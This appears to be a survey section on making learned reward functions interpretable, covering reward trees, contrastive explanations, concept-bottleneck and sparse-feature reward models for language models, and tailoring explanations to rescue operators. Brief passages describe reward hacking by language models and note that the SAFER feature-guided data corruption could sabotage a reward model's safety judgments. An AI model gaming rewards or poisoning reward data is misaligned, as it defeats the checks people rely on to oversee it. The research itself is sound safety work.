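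The tree merges states into regions, as some reward abstractions do, but the agent acts on the merged reward itself. The tree is therefore a complete explanation of the reward the agent uses, and any harm from merging affects the agent's behaviour rather than the reader's beliefs about the reward.

Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, refined the method and tested it on simulated aircraft. Their program learns a tree from preferences between pairs of flights:

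1. It gives each whole flight a score, so that preferred flights score higher.
2. It spreads each flight's score evenly over its steps and gives each region the average score of the steps in it.
3. It adds questions one at a time, choosing whichever most reduces the number of preferences the tree gets wrong.
4. It removes questions that add too little accuracy to justify a bigger tree.

Suppose three flights of 20 steps have scores of 40, 20 and 0, which is 2, 1 and 0 per step. Before the program adds any questions to the tree, all the steps are in one region, so the flights have equal totals and the tree can't predict which one a person prefers. The program then adds a question about whether the aircraft is below 50. The best flight is never below 50, the second is below it for 2 steps, and the worst is below it for 8. The low region gets a reward of (2 × 1 + 8 × 0) / 10 = 0.2, and the high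 region gets (20 × 2 + 18 × 1 + 12 × 0) / 50 = 1.16. The flights now total 23.2, 21.3 and 15.5, which puts them in the right order.

Bewley and colleagues compared agents trained with trees and with neural networks to measure how much performance agents lose when the reward function is readable. On their scale, 0 means an agent did as well as one with the true reward function, and 1 means it did no better than random. The table shows the median of ten runs.

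| Task | Neural network | Reward tree |
|---|---|---|
| Fly in formation with another aircraft | 0.000 | 0.120 |
| Chase an aircraft that turns randomly | −0.030 | 0.040 |
| Approach a runway | 0.014 | 0.050 |

The negative score means the agent did slightly better than one with the true reward function, perhaps because the learned reward gave it more guidance along the way.

The trees did worst on the formation-flying task, where the true reward was a simple weighted sum. A tree can only approximate a smooth slope with a series of steps, so a short list of weights would probably have been more accurate and easier to read. Bewley and colleagues suspect that the trees' disadvantage shrinks as the true reward becomes more complicated, but three tasks aren't enough to establish this. The preferences also came from a program that applied the true reward function. When the researchers made some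 of its answers wrong, performance held up until the error rate reached about 20%.

The trees had about 20 regions. The tree for the chasing task, which was examined most closely, had 17. It correctly gave a low reward below an altitude of 50, but it hadn't learned that the ideal distance from the other aircraft was 20, because none of its questions used a distance below 43.3. A reader who knew the task could spot this gap without watching the agent fly.

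A reader can also trace a region's reward back to the preferences behind it. The region below 50 contained 30 steps from four flights. In 49 comparisons between a flight that entered this region and one that entered the neighbouring region, the flight that stayed out of the region below 50 was always preferred. Someone who disagreed with the low reward could look up those comparisons.

Bewley and Lecue had earlier collected preferences from 62 people for four simpler tasks. In two of the tasks, agents trained on these preferences did almost as well as those trained on a program's preferences. In a third, a simulated car sometimes drove to its goal and sometimes made no attempt to reach it.

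The tree showed why. It correctly gave the highest reward for being very close to the goal, but it also penalised leaving a narrow corridor around the starting position. The car always started facing right, so most of the successful drives people had seen went straight ahead to a goal on that side. Because the method spreads credit evenly over a drive, it rewarded staying in the corridor as well as reaching the goal. Summarising the tree as rewarding closeness to the goal would have described its highest-reward region fairly but hidden this fault.

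Trees still need readable features, because each question in a tree tests one or more features. Bewley and colleagues supplied features such as distance and altitude. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) extends the approach to images, using trees that can be trained much like a neural network. But according to *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023), trees trained this way combine many features in each question, which makes them far harder to interpret when there are many inputs.

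The approach is more natural in fields where specialists already think in ranges. *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension* describes a method that learns a reward function from records of how doctors treated dangerously low blood pressure. The method divides vital signs and laboratory results into ranges and gives each combination of ranges a value. A clinical expert inspected the learned function and could say which parts made sense and which were probably artefacts. The function also included features that he might not have remembered to list. This was one expert's informal review, but such a check would be very difficult with a neural network.

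### Fitting a readable copy afterwards

A designer may want to keep a neural network that already works well. Michaud and colleagues describe a method for this case that Russell and Santos proposed in 2019. It fits a decision tree to the network's rewards to estimate which features matter most overall. It then uses LIME, which fits a simple model around one input at a time, to estimate which features matter in particular states. Russell and Santos argue that if the two rankings largely agree, people can trust these features as an explanation of the reward.

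Michaud and colleagues object that the network may have faults that its simplified copy doesn't reproduce. This could happen with the goal block. If the tree can use the feature "the agent is on the goal", a single question about it reproduces the network's rewards almost exactly in the original grid. Simple models fitted to individual states from that grid would rely on the same feature, so the two rankings would agree without showing what the network actually responds to.

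The copy can also use only the features the designer gives it. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the score display affected the reward network more than any other part of the screen. The displayed score changed at the same moment as the reward, so the network could predict the reward by detecting a change in those pixels. If the designer gave the tree only features such as the positions of submarines and divers, the tree would provide the best explanation available in those terms, but that explanation would leave out the score.

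Fitting concept weights by regression carries the same risk. A designer can reduce it by testing the copy on states that break the usual patterns, such as a grid with no goal block. But the designer has to think of those states, and a difference in rewards doesn't always affect agents' performance much. When Michaud and colleagues put two goal blocks in the grid, the network's outputs were badly wrong, yet agents trained on them did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward.

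### Showing contrasts instead of a summary

Wehner and colleagues leave the network unchanged and show people pairs of short paths. Both paths start from the same state, and each is shown with the average reward the network gives it. The viewer compares them to work out what the network rewards, as with the car that swerved.

Most possible pairs would teach the viewer very little, so the program looks for ones that score well on six criteria:

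- *Validity*: the two paths have very different rewards.
- *Proximity*: the paths are otherwise similar.
- *Diversity*: the pair adds something to the pairs already shown.
- *State importance*: the paths split at a moment when the agent's policy strongly favours some actions over others.
- *Realisticness*: the alternative is something the agent might plausibly do.
- *Sparsity*: the paths are short.

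Validity and realisticness can conflict. The program measures realisticness as the alternative's reward minus the original's, because an agent tends to do things that earn more. The swerving car earned 2 instead of 4, so it scores +2 on validity and −2 on realisticness. The program adds up the six criteria with adjustable weights and searches for a good pair from every state along the original path.

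Wehner and colleagues tested this on a reward network for a simulated burning building, where an agent rescues people and fights a fire. They trained a second neural network on 800 pairs, instead of showing the pairs to people, and checked how well it predicted rewards for new paths. Its predictions were much better with carefully chosen pairs than with random ones, but their correlation with the real rewards was no higher than 0.60, so they accounted for at most about 36% of the variation in reward.

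The second network is a poor stand-in for a person, and Wehner and colleagues don't claim that the result applies to people. Few people would study 800 pairs. The network also received 46 ready-made features, such as the average distance from an object, which a person would have to notice unaided. But people might recognise a rescue at once and need far fewer examples.

The criteria may matter differently for people too. Giving more weight to validity helped the second network most, while sparsity made little difference. But people can't compare dozens of features at once as a network can, so shorter paths could still be important for them.

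Contrasts avoid one weakness of a readable copy, because every reward the viewer sees comes directly from the network. But the viewer has to do the abstracting. Someone who watched pairs from the goal-block grid would probably conclude that the network rewards reaching the goal, unless one of the pairs happened to show the block removed.

### When the training data can't separate two explanations

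In *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023) trace many such faults to things that always occur together in the training data. Their example is a self-driving car that learns from drivers who stop for people walking dogs. The data contains no dogs on their own. The car might learn to stop for people whether or not they have dogs, for people with dogs, for people or dogs, or for any object at all, including a plastic bag. All of these rules fit the data, but some could lead the car to hit a stray dog.

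Merging features makes this worse. Suppose, for example, that people and dogs always appear together in the data, and stopping for them earns a reward of 10.

| What the car has learned | Person with dog | Person alone | Dog alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people matter | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| People and dogs matter equally | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Only dogs matter | 10 | 0 | 10 |

An abstraction that merged people and dogs into "living things on the road" would look the same for all three cars. It would also have zero distortion on the training data, so a designer who checked only the error would find nothing wrong. More data from the same roads wouldn't help if dogs never appeared alone there.

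Mahmud and colleagues' solution is a loop in which a human tester checks the agent's reasons as well as its rewards:

1. From ranked pairs of paths, the program estimates how likely each possible reward function is and picks the most likely one.
2. The tester chooses a situation from the training data and asks for an explanation. The agent reports its reward and how much each feature contributed.
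3. If the tester rejects the explanation, the agent shows another one, based on a different reward function that also fits the data. The tester picks whichever is closer to the right reasoning.
4. The program rules out or penalises reward functions that don't fit the tester's answers, and the loop repeats until the agent passes every test.

An explanation of the familiar scene of a person with a dog would show that the dog contributes almost nothing, so the tester doesn't have to imagine a dog on its own. This works only because the explanation lists the person and the dog separately.

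In theory, the loop can be quick. If the reward function is a weighted sum, each choice between two explanations halves the remaining possibilities on average, so seven choices rule out about 99% of them. This assumes the explanations are random and the tester never makes a mistake. In the experiments, reaching the highest accuracy took 64 choices with weighted sums and 256 with neural networks.

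The feedback corrected faults that extra training data had not. In one task, the test environment contained lava, which never appeared in training. Standard methods did not reliably avoid it, but agents corrected with signed explanations, which show whether a feature raises or lowers the reward, took safer paths.

Explanations without signs could be worse than no explanations. In the dog-walking task, agents lost an average of 15.6 points after feedback on maps that showed only how strongly each feature mattered. They lost 4.2 points with no explanations and 2.0 with signed explanations, the same as under the best possible policy. The maps correctly identified dogs as important but couldn't show whether the car should stop for them.

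Mahmud and colleagues do not report a trial with human testers, who might reject good explanations or tire long before the 256th choice. The loop also relies on features the tester can recognise, so it is better suited to a network whose inputs are "person" and "dog" than to one whose inputs are pixels.

### Reward models for language models

Developers of large language models face the same problem on a much larger scale. They often use people's choices between pairs of answers to train a *reward model*, a neural network that scores each answer a language model produces. They then train the language model to earn high scores. The reward model takes text as input and outputs a single number with no explanation.

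One remedy is to split the score into named attributes such as helpfulness, honesty and safety. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) presents a model that first rates each answer on concepts people can understand and then predicts the reward from those ratings. Labelling answers on many concepts is expensive, so the method collects only the labels estimated to be most informative. The model learned the concepts faster this way, without getting worse at predicting which answers people preferred.

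The result looks like a reward abstraction, with a few concepts and a score for each, but the concepts' names can mislead. *Do reward models encode what their labels claim*, an audit posted on the forum LessWrong, examined ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 labelled parts. Only one of the 19 predicted people's judgements better than chance on a dataset of ordinary human preferences, but 17 or 18 did on two more structured datasets.

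One success in 19 is about what luck alone would produce at the usual 5% threshold. Still, the "honesty" score might measure honesty well but fail to predict people's choices because they were choosing on other grounds. According to the audit, whether a label is meaningful depends on both the model and the data used to test it. A designer should therefore test the labels on the kind of answers the explanation's readers will judge.

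Sparse features instead start from what the network has already learned. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites the reward model's internal activity as a combination of many possible features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. This could supply the missing list of features, but there may be thousands, so someone would still have to group them.

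*SAFER* (2025) offers evidence that such features affect what a reward model does. The researchers used them to choose which training examples to corrupt, which made the model much worse at judging safety but barely changed its judgments of ordinary conversation. This is a stronger test than checking whether a feature's name sounds right, though it also shows how someone could use the method for sabotage. *SparseRM*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, uses sparse features to build a smaller preference model, mainly so that training takes fewer resources.

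Developers can also write the reward as a *rubric*, a list of criteria in plain language. For example, a rubric for medical questions might give 5 points for telling the user to seek urgent care when necessary, 3 for asking about current medicines, and −4 for naming a drug without a warning. Another language model checks an answer against each criterion, and a program adds up the points.

A rubric is the closest of these to the coffee robot's list of weights, and a designer could merge its criteria in the same way. But the rubric describes the reward accurately only if the language model that applies it follows the criteria as written. If the model counts a vague "consider seeing someone" as urgent advice, the written criterion misrepresents what earns points.

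### Compressing a model is not explaining it

Some reward models also use the information bottleneck, the method that Sanneman and colleagues used to group squares and colours. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses it to reduce *reward hacking*, in which a language model earns high scores through features unrelated to what people want, such as length. The bottleneck limits how much information passes through the middle of the reward model.

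Liu and Shukla (2026), in *Compression at a Cost*, examined what such a bottleneck removes from reward models trained on safety data. They trained sparse autoencoders on the model's internal activity just before and after the bottleneck and tracked individual features through it at different compression strengths. The spurious features disappeared completely, but the safety-relevant features also weakened. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the best compressed model scored lower on average than an ordinary one.

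The bottleneck outputs a list of unnamed numbers for the next layer of the network. Nobody reads this compressed version, so these results aren't evidence about how people understand simpler explanations. A model could pass on very few bits and still be completely unreadable, which is why Liu and Shukla needed another tool to see what information the bottleneck had kept.

Mistaken merges also have different effects in an explanation and in a reward model. If a designer merges victims and kits in an explanation, the rescue robot's rewards for them are still 10 and 6, so only the reader is misled. The robot's reward function can no longer distinguish them if a bottleneck merges them inside the reward model. A designer can replace a bad explanation in an afternoon, but repairing a badly compressed reward model requires retraining it and any agent that learned from it.

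### Readable to whom?

None of these methods appears to have been tested in an experiment that measured people's understanding of a learned reward function or their workload. Bewley and Lecue's 62 participants supplied preferences but weren't asked to explain or use the resulting trees. Liu and Shukla measured features and test scores.

Bewley and colleagues describe a tree with about 20 regions as readily interpretable, but this is a judgement rather than a finding. In Narayanan and colleagues' maze experiment, trees with only nine or ten endpoints counted as large. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes a user study that found significant differences in how interpretable people considered a decision tree, a list of rules and a neural network, but all three represented policies. A policy tree ends in an action, whereas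 someone reading a reward tree still has to work out the agent's plan.

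## How can a designer choose and adjust an abstraction?

A designer with several readable versions of a reward function has to decide which one to show a particular person. Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, recommend starting from what the person needs to know. They assign one level of explanation to each of the three parts of situation awareness: noticing, understanding and predicting.

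### What, why and what next

| Level | What the explanation covers | Rescue robot example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | What the agent is doing or has decided | It is taking two medical kits to the east stairwell |
| 2. Comprehension | Why, in terms of its goals | It values a victim more than a kit |
| 3. Projection | What it will do next, or would do if something changed | It will turn back if the floor starts to give way |

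Sanneman and Shah place rewards and costs at the comprehension level, so a reward abstraction covers only part of what most users need. A skilled user can sometimes work out the agent's next move from its rewards. But the calculation is often too complex to do by hand or in the time available, in which case the designer should give the user the prediction directly.

Users can make two kinds of predictions. In *forward simulation*, they predict the result of a change, such as where the robot will go if someone closes the east stairwell. In *backward reasoning*, they work out what change would produce a given result, such as the robot searching the school first.

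Sanneman and Shah recommend *goal-directed task analysis*, an established method from human factors research, for finding out what a user needs at each level. The designer writes down the user's goals, breaks them into smaller goals and lists the decisions each one involves. For every decision, the designer notes what the user has to perceive, comprehend and predict. In their example, an engineer and a scientist supervise a rover looking for water on another planet. Both need to know which experiments the rover has planned, but the engineer also needs to know whether the battery will last until the next one.

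SAFE-AI is a proposal, and the paper calls for experiments to find out where it works. It is particularly unclear whether it suits slower tasks, such as checking a reward function at a desk, because most research on situation awareness concerns fast-changing situations such as flying a plane.

### How much at once, and how often

Even relevant information can overload a user. Sanneman and Shah distinguish *local* workload, which depends on how much information a single message contains, from *global* workload, which depends on how many messages a person receives in a given time.

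For local workload, they cite George Miller's 1956 rule that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory, give or take two. By that rule, someone already tracking four ambulances has room for about three more items. The rule is only a rough guide, since people don't have to memorise a list that stays on the screen.

Messages that are short enough to read can still arrive too often. If each takes ten seconds to read, one every two minutes uses about 8% of the person's time, and one every thirty seconds uses a third.

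A designer who sets a limit in advance on how much information to send should test it, because sending less doesn't always help. Sanneman and Shah cite several military studies in which more information about an agent improved performance without significantly affecting workload.

### From a decision to an explanation

Combining SAFE-AI with the research on reward abstractions gives a procedure with six steps:

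1. State the decision the user has to make.
2. List the distinctions in the reward function that could change that decision.
3. Set a limit on how much the user can read at once and how often.
4. Generate several candidate abstractions.
5. Discard every candidate that hides a distinction on the list.
6. Test the rest on people like the user, measuring their decisions and their workload.

This sequence combines separately published ideas, and nobody has validated it as a whole. Researchers have tried most of the parts only on other kinds of explanation, if at all.

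The second step is probably the hardest, because people often name something that matters only as a means to something else. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) describes a way to deal with this. The designer lists the task's objectives, asks why each one is important, and repeats the question until the answers reach fundamental objectives. The designer then looks for measurable quantities to represent them.

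A designer can use the same questions to find out what an explanation has to show. For example, a rescue coordinator might say that fuel matters because a robot without it blocks the corridor for everyone else. She therefore needs to know how the robot weighs the risk of getting stranded, which an explanation in litres of fuel wouldn't tell her.

A program can supply candidates for the fourth step by calculating each abstraction's complexity and distortion. But the designer should complete the fifth step before comparing average errors, because the most accurate abstraction of a given length may hide information the user needs.

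### A field operator with ten seconds

Suppose the rescue robot now has six features, with these invented weights:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Injured victims reached | 10 |
| Walking victims led out | 8 |
| Medical kits delivered | 6 |
| Fuel used | −2 |
| Damage to the robot | −3 |
| Danger to people nearby | −9 |

A field operator directs a human team and monitors the robot. Each time the robot picks a destination, she has about ten seconds to approve it or send the robot somewhere else.

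To make her decision, she needs to distinguish victims from kits, because her own team can carry kits if the robot won't. She also needs to distinguish danger to people from damage to the robot, because she would stop a trip that endangered someone but not one that only dented the robot. She is busy, so she can take in only three lines.

The table compares four candidates. The error is the share of the reward's variance that each one loses, assuming the features vary independently and equally.

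| Candidate | Lines | Error | Victims and kits separate? | Danger and robot costs separate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help given 8, robot costs −2.5, danger −9 | 3 | 3% | No | Yes |
| Victims helped 9, kits 6, all losses −4.7 | 3 | 10% | Yes | No |
| Victims helped 9, kits 6, danger −9 | 3 | 5% | Yes | Yes, by omitting robot costs |
| Victims helped 9, kits 6, robot costs −2.5, danger −9 | 4 | 1% | Yes | Yes |

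The version with "help given" is the most accurate one that fits in three lines, so a program that minimised error would choose it. But it gives 16 points both for leading out two walking victims and for delivering two kits, whereas the robot actually gives 16 for the victims and 12 for the kits. An operator who relied on this version couldn't tell whether her team should bring the kits.

Only the version with victims, kits and danger meets both requirements within the limit, but the operator sometimes won't be able to see why the robot refuses a trip. For example, if leading out one walking victim would cause three units of damage, the trip is worth −1 to the robot, so it stays where it is, although the three lines suggest that the trip is worth 9.

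The designer could deal with this by having the robot send an extra line only when fuel or damage changes its plan. Each message then stays short, but there are more of them, so the designer has to check the global limit again. Labeling the three lines as a simplification would also help keep the operator from mistaking a refusal for a malfunction.

The message should begin with where the robot is going and what would make it turn back, so that the operator doesn't have to work out the destination from the weights. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, describes a similar real system for firefighters, in which a robot proposes its next stopping point, explains the choice and drives there by itself, so that nobody has to steer it by camera through smoke.

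Sanneman and Shah recommend testing the remaining candidates by freezing a simulated mission at random moments and questioning the user. The operator might have to say where the robot is heading, why it chose the victims over the kits, and whether it would carry on if a bystander entered the corridor. The designer can then compare the operator's answers with the facts of the simulation.

### An engineer with an afternoon

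An engineer has to decide before the mission whether the same robot has the right goals. Any of the 15 comparisons between its six weights could be wrong, so no candidate in the table works for her, not even the one with only 1% error. If the robot had learned to value walking victims more than injured ones, "victims helped" would not show it.

She should therefore see all six weights. Groups can still be useful as headings, and she has time to read the weights under them. She may also want projections, such as what the robot would do if its weight on danger were halved.

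A robot with forty features would have 780 pairs of features to compare, and the designer would need to know which to check first. The method in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* could help because it produces every weighting that fits people's stated preferences. If some of these weightings rank injured victims above walking victims and others rank them below, the stated preferences don't determine which should rank higher. An explanation could list such undetermined pairs first.

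For an engineer reading at a desk, the designer could plant errors, for example by swapping the weights on kits and walking victims, and count how many the engineer finds with each version of the explanation. This makes more sense in that setting than freezing a simulation.

### When a single number is enough

Muslimani and colleagues developed a score that compares a reward function with an expert's ranking of example paths. The score is about as abstract as an explanation can get, because it doesn't show what the function rewards. It still raised practitioners' success at choosing between reward functions from 65% to 93%, probably because it came close to answering which one they should choose.

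Three of the 11 participants chose perfectly from the reward functions alone, and did so faster than when they also had the score and a chart. The researchers suggest that the chart gave these three more to process. Six others spent longer with the reward functions alone and still chose worse, so the extra time did not make up for the missing information. Each person made only a few choices, so luck may have contributed to some of the perfect results.

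The participants also disagreed about how much detail they wanted. Most preferred the score and the chart together, because the chart showed which paths the reward function ranked differently from the expert. Two liked the score alone least, because it seemed too condensed to act on.

In practice the score would probably be less reliable. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own performance measure, so it contained none of the mistakes or contradictions a real coordinator might introduce. The score also reflects only behaviour in the example paths. If none of the rescue robot's example paths endangered a bystander, a badly wrong weight on danger would not affect the score. The engineer could use the score to choose between two reward functions, but she would still have to read the weights before approving one.

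### Matching the explanation to a role

The procedure so far produces one explanation for each kind of user. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style*, Kap (2022) tested this sort of adaptation in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. Forty-six participants acted as team leaders and made decisions with advice from a robot.

Kap first used a questionnaire to find which style of explanation people ranked best in each kind of situation. In the main experiment, one group received the top-ranked style for each situation and the other received styles at random. All the styles contained the same amount of information.

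| Measure | Random styles | Adapted styles | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot (out of 7) | 4.84 | 5.32 | 0.016 |
| Satisfaction with explanations (out of 7) | 5.07 | 5.87 | 0.046 |
| How understandable the robot seemed (out of 7) | 5.33 | 5.99 | 0.006 |
| Situation awareness (out of 100) | 82.1 | 83.9 | 0.46 |
| Survivors saved | 34.4% | 36.2% | 0.43 |

People with adapted explanations felt better about the robot, but they didn't significantly outperform the others. The difference between the groups was less than half a survivor, out of 21 on the map.

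The design of the experiment may explain some of this. The situation awareness test was too easy, because a participant who placed the robot at position (15, 15) when it was at (30, 30) could still get 6 points out of 10. Both groups also received the same information, so it isn't surprising that they rescued similar numbers of people. An abstraction changes what information people get, so it could have a larger effect on their performance, for better or worse.

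The comparison also favoured adaptation because the baseline picked styles at random, which few designers would do. Kap acknowledges that people may have trusted the adapted robot more simply because it was consistent. Everyone in the adapted group received the same styles, so the study provides no evidence about tailoring explanations to individuals.

More trust isn't necessarily better either. Sanneman and Shah argue that explanations should match people's trust to what a system can do, because too much trust leads people to rely on it when they shouldn't. Kap's results don't show whether the participants trusted the robot too little at first.

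### Adjusting the amount of detail during a task

In *Personalized Agent Explanations for Human-Agent Teamwork*, Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues (2023) varied how much explanation each person received during a task. Sixty people had eight minutes to rescue victims with the help of a software agent. One version of the agent gave more of its reasoning when it predicted that the person would do badly. A second gave less when it estimated that the person's workload was high, and a third gave more when the person seemed to trust it less. A control version varied the amount at random.

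The version that responded to poor performance lowered scores. Its users averaged 19.2 points, compared with 25.0 in the control group. The difference is almost the value of one critically injured victim, who was worth 6 points. Its users were still more satisfied with their explanations, by 4.23 to 3.74.

The likely cause is that people who fell behind received more to read, which took up time they needed for the rescue and put them further behind. The rule might have worked in a task without a deadline, where a struggling user can stop and study.

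A field operator who is falling behind therefore probably needs a shorter explanation. The version that responded to workload roughly did this, and people trusted it more than the control. But it didn't significantly reduce their workload or improve their score, so the evidence against the wrong rule is stronger than the evidence for this one. Each group had only about 15 people.

### Balancing preference with performance

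If people can prefer explanations that slow them down, an agent that learns their preferences could harm their performance. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to balance the two. Their participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a city. At each junction, an assistant suggested a turn and explained it with a sentence, a decision tree or a picture that highlighted the relevant parts of the scene.

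About 30% of the suggestions were wrong. An attentive reader could spot these because their explanations included an irrelevant feature, such as the weather.

In a first study with 30 people, participants strongly preferred sentences and accepted bad advice less often with them than with pictures. Decision trees were the least popular and took the longest to read, but people who used them were less likely to make several mistakes in a row. People didn't reliably do best with their favourite format. *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study Measuring Diverse Explainability* (Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay, 2023), an earlier report from the same research group, found that some people had strong preferences that went against the majority's.

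For a second study with 60 people, Silva and colleagues built an agent that kept two records for each person, one of the formats they liked and one of the formats that helped them turn correctly. It turned each record into a set of probabilities and combined them:

d_B = λ d_P + (1 − λ) d_T

Here d_P is the probability of showing each format based on the person's preferences, d_T is the probability based on their performance, and d_B is the mixture the agent uses. A neural network predicted which way the person would turn. If the predicted turn was correct, λ was high and the agent mostly followed the person's preferences. If it was a mistake, λ was low and the agent mostly showed the formats that had helped before.

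Suppose someone dislikes decision trees but does well with them, so trees have a probability of 0.1 in d_P and 0.6 in d_T. When the network predicts a correct turn with 80% confidence, the agent shows a tree with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. When the network predicts a mistake with 80% confidence, the probability rises to 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.50.

People accepted significantly less bad advice and took shorter routes with this agent than with one that followed only their preferences. They gave the preference-only agent more positive feedback at the junctions, but seemed to think less of it afterwards. Silva and colleagues conclude that people cared more about reaching their destination than about getting the format they had asked for.

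The balancing may not have been necessary, since the combined agent didn't do significantly better than one that considered only performance or one that gave everybody sentences. But the 60 participants were divided among four comparisons, so the study could easily have missed moderate differences. An agent like this is most useful when nobody knows in advance which format works best, because it can learn this without a separate study.

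A similar agent would be harder to build for the rescue robot. The driving agent had the correct turn for every junction, so it could count mistakes as they happened. During a rescue, nobody may know until much later whether the operator should have approved a trip. The driving agent also chose only the format of the explanation, not its content, whereas switching between reward abstractions would change what the person could learn.

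### Should users choose their own level of detail?

A designer could avoid this modelling by letting people choose the level of detail. They know what they are trying to do and how busy they are, and a fixed level will be wrong for some of them. The three practitioners who needed only the reward functions could have ignored the chart, and the others could have opened it.

But people can't always tell which explanation helps them, so many may pick a less useful one if given a free choice. In the coffee-robot study by Merker and colleagues, the learned reward improved only when the robot named an uncertain feature. Five of the 12 participants preferred that condition, while five others preferred to watch the robot carry out its path.

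A more basic difficulty is that people won't ask for a detail unless they suspect it is missing. An operator who sees "help given" has no particular reason to open it and look for a difference between victims and kits. She is most likely to look once the robot has surprised her, which may be too late. A user short of time is the least likely to open anything.

A reasonable compromise is to let users add detail but not remove the distinctions their decision depends on. The operator could open a fourth line about costs to the robot during a quiet spell and close it when the radio gets busy. The lines for victims, kits and danger would stay on the screen.
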